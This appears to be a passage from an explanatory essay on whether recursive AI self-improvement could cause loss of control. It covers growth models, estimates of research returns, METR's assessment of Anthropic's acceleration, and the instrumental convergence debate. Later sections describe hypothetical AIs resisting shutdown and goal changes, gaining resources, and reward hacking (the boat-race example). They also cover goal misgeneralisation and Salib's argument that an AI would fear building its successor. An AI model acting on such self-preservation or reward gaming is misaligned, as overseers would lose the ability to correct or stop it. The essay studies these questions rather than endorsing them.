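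Data is a bigger obstacle in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research has the same advantage, since a program can measure whether a change made training faster, but progress in biology often depends on slow and noisy experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without a similar rise in its broader abilities. This matters to the argument about losing control because a runaway loop in AI research could still fall short of superintelligence, which requires surpassing people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

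Some tasks may also be hard to automate, which would limit how much AI could speed up research. Suppose a research project has ten equally long stages and AI completes nine of them instantly. The remaining stage still takes a tenth of the project's original time, so the project goes only ten times faster.

Tadepalli models this friction by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He finds that an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, so each gets less of it.

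In Tadepalli's model, there are always some tasks that only people can do, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. An explosion therefore doesn't require Premise 1 in its strict form, that AI takes over the work entirely. But in a world like the one he models, research would stop if the remaining people stopped working.

Bottlenecks can end an acceleration. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If the two costs start out equal, eliminating one only halves the total. They call a burst of progress that ends this way a "growth spurt", and they think such spurts are likely.

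Finally, some processes take a fixed amount of time however many researchers there are. The most important seems to be the training run, which can last three months or more. Developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow the loop. Mathematically, this slowdown determines whether growth can become infinite.

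### The growth equation

A simple equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the capability of AI systems and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace and has nothing to do with the k of a nuclear chain reaction. The growth exponent, p, expresses the strength of the feedback, because doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After t years, A is (1 + t/2)^2 if p = 0.5, e^t if p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)^2 if p = 1.5.

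| Time | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 years | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three curves look fairly similar for the first few months, but they differ in how long each doubling takes. With p = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes about eight months, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into two years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve becomes infinite a singularity. In this example, it falls 1/(p − 1) years after the start for any p above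 1.

In this equation, A eventually passes every level whatever the value of p, but p determines how soon. A reaches 100 after 18 years when p = 0.5, 4.6 years when p = 1, and 1.8 years when p = 1.5.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the exponent from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

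L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size produces exponential growth in A. If β is 1, that workforce adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

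Now suppose AI systems do all the research and A measures their efficiency. Doubling A then lets the same compute, C, run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays the same, δC^λ is constant and corresponds to k, so the exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. The growing workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of ideas subtracts β.

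Ord writes r for this exponent, but Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort, which their supplement defines as r = λ/β. This is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does the research, every doubling of A also doubles the workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort more than doubles A. If r is below 1, each doubling of effort improves A too little to double the effort again.

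*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1). Because β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is, and both equal 1 when λ = β.

Away from the threshold, r and p can be quite different. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, then r is still 2, but p is only 1.1. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, A becomes infinite after two years in the first case and after ten in the second, so r alone does not determine the date. This is easy to miss because the central estimates in the supplement, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give about 1.39 for both r and p, which happens only because β is so close to 1.

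The derivation depends on A measuring efficiency. Ord says that it describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and does not model an actual intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues obtain the same equation for gains in capability, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

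The exponent can also change as A grows. Bottlenecks would lower it, and a deliberate policy could too. Li and colleagues work out what happens if developers move part of the AI workforce from improving capability to other work, such as overseeing AI. Moving a constant share only postpones the explosion, but a growing share can prevent it. On the supplement's figures, diverting 47% of the workforce by the time A has risen tenfold, and 85% by a thousandfold, would reduce the explosion to exponential growth. Somebody would still need the authority and the will to enforce this while competitors did not do the same.

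### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He gives the counterexample

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate rises as A rises, so A eventually outruns every exponential curve. But log A increases very slowly. If A is 2 at the start and time is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It passes 10^100 before the end of the sixth year, and it is still finite then and at every later date.

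Each small step upwards takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed of improvement at that point, f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time, ∫ dA/f(A). If f(A) is A^1.5 and A starts at 1, the total is two years. If f(A) is A log A, the total has no limit, so A never reaches infinity.

This kind of growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log A, because they learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that even mild diminishing returns could take the loop outside that range. His more important argument is about how long each cycle of the loop takes.

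The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of one turn of the loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If each turn of the software loop requires a new model, a generation currently lasts months.

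If every generation takes at least three months, at most eight fit into two years and at most forty into ten. Each generation raises A by a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the increases become.

Under this rule, A stays finite in the earlier example with p = 1.5. Suppose A increases once every three months by a quarter of A^1.5, the amount that three months' work at its current speed would add. After two years, when the continuous curve becomes infinite, A is about 18. It is about 1,700 after three years and 400 billion after four. In the last quarter of the fourth year, A grows about 3,000-fold, equivalent to doubling every eight days. The doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months, and only the generation time determines whether A can become infinite.

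For A to become infinite by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many turns before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which every doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles every three months. That growth is still extremely fast, but it is exponential, so the speed never becomes infinite.

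The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive turns take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their lengths approach zero, but the total time still grows without limit. If the turns do shrink fast enough, even adding 1 to A on every turn would be sufficient. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

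Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a delay equation, in which each improvement starts to help with research only after a fixed delay. Any such delay, however short, rules out a singularity. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, A would go from a thousand to a million in 6.4 months, and to a trillion in the next 6.4. The proof does not cover systems in which some of the feedback is instantaneous.

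Some turns already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements unless the model changes too, which takes longer. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement, not part of the proof. The minimum length of a turn also matters a lot in practice. If it were one second, more than 30 million turns would fit into a year, and a proof that A remains finite would not be very reassuring.

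### What "unbounded growth" can mean here

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Chan and colleagues treat the singularity as the point where the model breaks down. They note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, wherever those are.

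The same kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve matched the past quite well, but population growth has slowed since the late 1960s.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is much stricter than Chan and colleagues' definition, so evidence against an explosion in Cunningham's sense may not be evidence against one in Chan's. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

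Ord suggests a more realistic course, in which progress starts out exponential at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may settle into a new and much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. The accelerating phase is temporary, but it could cover a very large range of capability.

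It would be hard to tell which curve progress was following while it was happening. Ord points out that growth rates can rise steadily forever without producing a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a singularity might seem to be coming even if it wasn't.

The equations give limited support to the claim that AI is unbounded. The modellers left out a maximum level for simplicity, so its absence is not evidence for premise 2. The derivation of p also sets human labour to zero by writing L = CA, so it assumes that growth needs no further human input, which is what premise 1 has to establish.

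Even a measurement that did go to infinity might mean less than it seems to. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before making a mistake. This becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, although its reliability has only reached 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, is somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

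Humans could lose control of AI even if its progress stayed finite and did not keep speeding up. Ord notes that if AI research ran at a constant ten times its human pace, every year would bring a decade of progress. A government that would otherwise have had five years to recognise a dangerous project and agree on a response would have six months.

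## What has been measured of the loop so far

Nobody has yet watched the self-improvement loop run without people, so researchers have to estimate r, the returns to research effort, from past progress. AI companies now provide more direct evidence by publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. In November 2026, an outside group also reported on how fast one of those companies was improving its models.

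### Estimates of r

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research by comparing how fast each had advanced with how fast its workforce had grown. They measured the workforce by counting the people who had published papers in the subfield. Their central values, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9. Above 1, progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research.

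The 90% credible intervals, which under the model have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop would fade. Using author counts could also make the estimate of r too high or too low, for example if a subfield borrowed ideas from a neighbouring one whose workforce was growing at a different rate.

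Chan and colleagues average r across the three subfields, which gives about 1.39, and then assume that AI does all the research and nothing else slows progress. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With r at 1.39, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

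The answer changes a lot with r. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) at 1.01.

| r | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 13-fold | 9 months |
| 1.39 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 90,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.05 | About 10^20-fold | Nearly 10 years |

Software seems very unlikely to become 10^20 times as efficient, so with r at 1.05 the acceleration would probably fade long before progress was ten times as fast. An r just above 1 may therefore be little more dangerous than one just below it.

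The times in the table also depend on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every nine months, and starting from that pace would make all the times in the table roughly twice as long. However, this measure is narrow and leaves out gains on practical tasks.

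Other estimates are mostly lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found across several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *GATE* treats the parameter it derives from this value as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

It is also not entirely clear which kind of efficiency to measure. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, meaning how much work a finished model does with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on inference. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. This estimate comes from a few models over a short period, so he pools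 it with three estimates based on training and gets a factor of 2.5. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have meanwhile grown by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency factor by the logarithm of the staff factor gives a ratio of 1.05 to 1.08. The inference estimate alone would give 1.3 to 1.4.

All these figures come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, which probably makes r look too high. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. An estimate that gives researchers all the credit for such gains will overstate what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

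*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for growth to accelerate, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that developers should prepare for the possibility. The newer estimates do not seem to settle the question either.

### Two objections to the growth assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumption is implausible from the start. In his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that predicting an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He disputes, among other things, the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

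Thorstad points to cases where returns have fallen. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In chess and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow any loop.

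The chip example is weaker than it looks, because ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below 1. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of the transistor count, so r was about 5. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows.

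The point about performance is harder to answer, because the equations for the loop mostly describe efficiency. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes a system only somewhat better at thinking, the loop could accelerate without ever producing a superintelligence. Thorstad's argument does not show that this will happen, but historical estimates of r do not rule it out.

Limited computing power could also stop the loop, even if r were high. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this possibility in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they do. The companies have the most relevant data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report it.

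### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in early 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Apollo Research, reports that the share was above 90% by November. These figures measure how much of the code AI writes, not how much of the thinking it does. An engineer who works out exactly what a program should do before Claude writes it has still done much of the work.

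Anthropic also rates its research on a scale proposed by outside researchers, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work, while people direct it closely, make the decisions and combine the results. At level 4, AI leads and people supervise only broadly. Anthropic rates more than 90% of its AI research at level 3 or above. The share that Claude leads rose from 1% or less early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so they depend partly on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

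Even on these ratings, Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Its autonomy still falls some way short of what premise 1 requires.

OpenAI publishes different figures, which makes the companies hard to compare. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. The company had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it said it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" on the second goal.

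The amount of agent labour is a poor guide to how fast research moves. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but it reports that a Claude session is waiting for human input around 80% of the time. Agents also fail at some tasks that are quite basic for a researcher. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete, though the tasks can take them hours or days.

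All that waiting shows that the loop still depends heavily on people. It also gives companies a strong reason to remove them, since each step they automate makes the remaining human steps a larger share of the delay. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

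### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published the most detailed outside study of the loop so far. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment for the study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

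In August, Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of the same report was more equivocal, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

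In September Anthropic was still fairly cautious. Its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher central figure. Most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

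The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

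Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI would account for a rise from 1 to about 1.8. Different analyses of the benchmark data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4.

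A sceptic could give more weight to the 1.4 than to the 1.9. The 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, and METR acknowledges that the company's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. The index also favours tasks with answers that a program can check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Another possible explanation for the gap between the two figures is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

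Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could also see a single jump with Mythos, a model from earlier in 2026, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz concedes that this was a valid reading, but argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models contradict it. METR based its 1.9 on data that included such models. Mowshowitz's reply seems reasonable, although few people outside Anthropic can check it.

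Anthropic staff reported far larger effects than METR found. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go about twice as fast, so the staff's estimate and METR's could both be right. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but there is no particular reason to think people have become better at judging their effect.

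METR (2026) had already criticized a similar survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

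METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data will be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. If that held up, it would weaken the objection about experiments, but METR changed its mind about this several times as it learned more and is not confident in its current view. Its researchers also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

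Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason to keep them from competitors, though it would not prevent Anthropic from showing them to a government.

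### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

A doubling of pace does not show that r is above 1, because leading laboratories have kept adding staff and chips, and better AI tools can speed up research for a while even if each gain produces a smaller one after it. The stricter test is whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and chips stopped increasing.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to apply that test in September 2026. They estimate that progress would pass it only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to about four times. On this estimate, the loop is speeding up research but would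 slow down if left to itself.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on the kind of self-reported gains that METR distrusts, so the true figure is below 9% if engineers exaggerate. The team also says there is ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

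Tom Cunningham also contributed to METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the two results are compatible. An AI system could double the pace of research in a growing company and still fall short of the 15% needed to sustain the acceleration. But METR sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration, because it found no clear sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

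### Forecasts of automated research

Most current forecasts extend recent trends. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues note that if this continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete research projects that take an expert several months. But the measure may be becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

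Other forecasts are sooner. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's ratings that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts the full loop less than a year away. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will start developing its successors without human involvement.

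The ratings allow only rough conclusions. Growth in the share of research that Claude leads must slow, because at its rate between February and August 2026 the share would pass 100% within three months. Six months of data from the low end of the curve do not show whether it will level off near 100% or well below. The last tasks to be automated may also be the hardest. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

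## Whether a system would want to improve itself and resist control

If AI systems come to run AI research without people, the outcome will depend partly on what those systems try to do. Premise 4 is that they would pursue aims of their own and resist correction. The main argument for it is that certain things are useful for almost any aim, so a capable system would probably seek them whatever its developers asked it to do.

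### The instrumental argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea a little more cautiously. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve other goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

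Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would have reasons to:

1. Stay in operation, because it will make no more paper clips once someone switches it off.
2. Keep its goal unchanged, because a version of itself that cared about staples would make fewer paper clips.
3. Gain resources, because metal, money and computing power all help to make paper clips.
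4. Become more capable, because a better planner will find better ways to make them.

A more modest goal might not remove these reasons. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue if nothing else it could do is worth more.

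Omohundro discusses unusual systems that would want to change their own goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals.

None of this requires malice. The paper-clip maker resists being switched off for the same reason it orders more wire, which is to make more paper clips. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill out their tax returns because their other goals would suffer if they didn't, and he points out that nobody would call this a drive.

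The argument does not require the system to be conscious. In "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk", Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note that a system only has to be very good at tasks that help it gain power.

The argument also needs what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Otherwise a superintelligence might realise that making paper clips is not worthwhile. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for that kind of intelligence, but they argue that a system could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity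 without reflecting on their goals in this way. This is a good reply, but it shows only that dangerous goals can survive in an intelligent agent, not how often they would.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to a system that has lasting goals, can plan and has an opportunity to act.

A system that answers one question and then starts over has little reason to protect its future. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects developers to build systems with goals because such systems are good at complicated tasks, and he thinks training might produce goals even if nobody intends it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote a report on the subject in 2019, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Some writers also argue that any sufficiently advanced system will behave as if it had a consistent goal, because otherwise others could manipulate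 it into bad bargains. Bales and colleagues point out that avoiding manipulation is less directly linked to having such a goal than this argument suggests.

A system's goals also matter. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are random. He concludes that such an agent has no better than even odds of choosing to promote its own survival, enhance its own thinking or acquire resources, though he finds some weaker biases in how it would choose. Even odds would not be very reassuring if the agent were a superintelligence. Real systems won't have random goals, because, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes, human intentions and training methods will constrain them. Those constraints could make real systems safer than Gallow's agent. They could also make them more dangerous, since companies will presumably want systems that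 finish long projects despite obstacles.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a pure language model cannot really plan. He allows that some newer systems do a form of search, in which they generate many possible answers and a separate network picks the best.

Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may not seek resources if it has no easy way to get them, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them all.

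Bostrom is especially guarded about self-improvement. Becoming more intelligent takes time, effort and computing power, and an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its brain. But Bostrom sees a very strong reason for self-improvement in at least one special case, where an agent has fairly open-ended goals and could become the first superintelligence.

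### LeCun's objection

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, but he disputes that intelligence would give them a motive to take control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American's blog network, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.

Intelligence does not always come with a desire for dominance. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and the humans who seek power are rarely the cleverest. The two seem linked because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and reproduce. Natural selection also gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems have never been through it, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have that instinct. In their view, intelligence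 in a machine can serve whatever goals people set for it.

LeCun is probably right about instincts, and Bostrom also warns against assuming that machines will have human passions. But the instrumental argument does not depend on instincts. People gave the paper-clip maker its goal, and it would block its off switch because it would make fewer paper clips if it were switched off.

A better defence of LeCun's view would be that people can choose goals carefully enough to avoid this. He and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being as if designers could install it directly, but present training methods are much less direct. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for certain results and adjust it so that it earns more reward. Bales and colleagues describe a system rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles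 to collect points instead of trying to win the race.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. These results show that a system can learn goals that differ from the ones people set, and LeCun's objection depends on the two being the same. The results do not establish premise 4, because neither system tried to dominate anyone.

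Selection might also act on AI systems later. If programs copied themselves with small variations, those that were hard to delete would tend to leave more copies. A recent paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* warned of "Evolvable AI". Boudry disputes that warning in *What Does AI Want?*, and answers the title's question in his subtitle with "nothing much". For now, developers decide which models to keep, and they have commercial reasons to prefer obedient ones.

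### Salib's argument: the AI has a control problem too

One can also accept nearly all of the instrumental argument and still doubt that an AI would improve itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons a superintelligence would threaten people. He says readers can take words such as "fear" as metaphors, because his argument only requires that a system act as if it had fears and goals.

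He relies on three premises of his own:

- An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result.
- Such an AI would probably recognise the danger before it knew how to remove it.
- AIs that feared self-improvement could collectively prevent it.

Suppose AI1 makes paper clips, has roughly human ability and could build a stronger system, AI2. It cannot verify what AI2 will value.

If AI1 tells AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may dismantle the hardware AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 a copy of AI1's goal may not help. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, so AI1 may value only the paper clips it makes itself. AI2 would then value only the ones it makes, and the two would compete for metal. Exact copies of AI1 could have the same problem.

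If AI1 instead trained AI2 with the same reward code, AI2 might still end up with a different goal, because AI1's own goal may have misgeneralised. If AI1 learned to make paper clips by bending metal, it may have come to value the bending. AI2 might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would then make more paper clips, but AI1 would regard this as a disaster because the metal would no longer be bent. AI1 also could not easily copy its actual goal into AI2, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. AI1 would run the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate machine.

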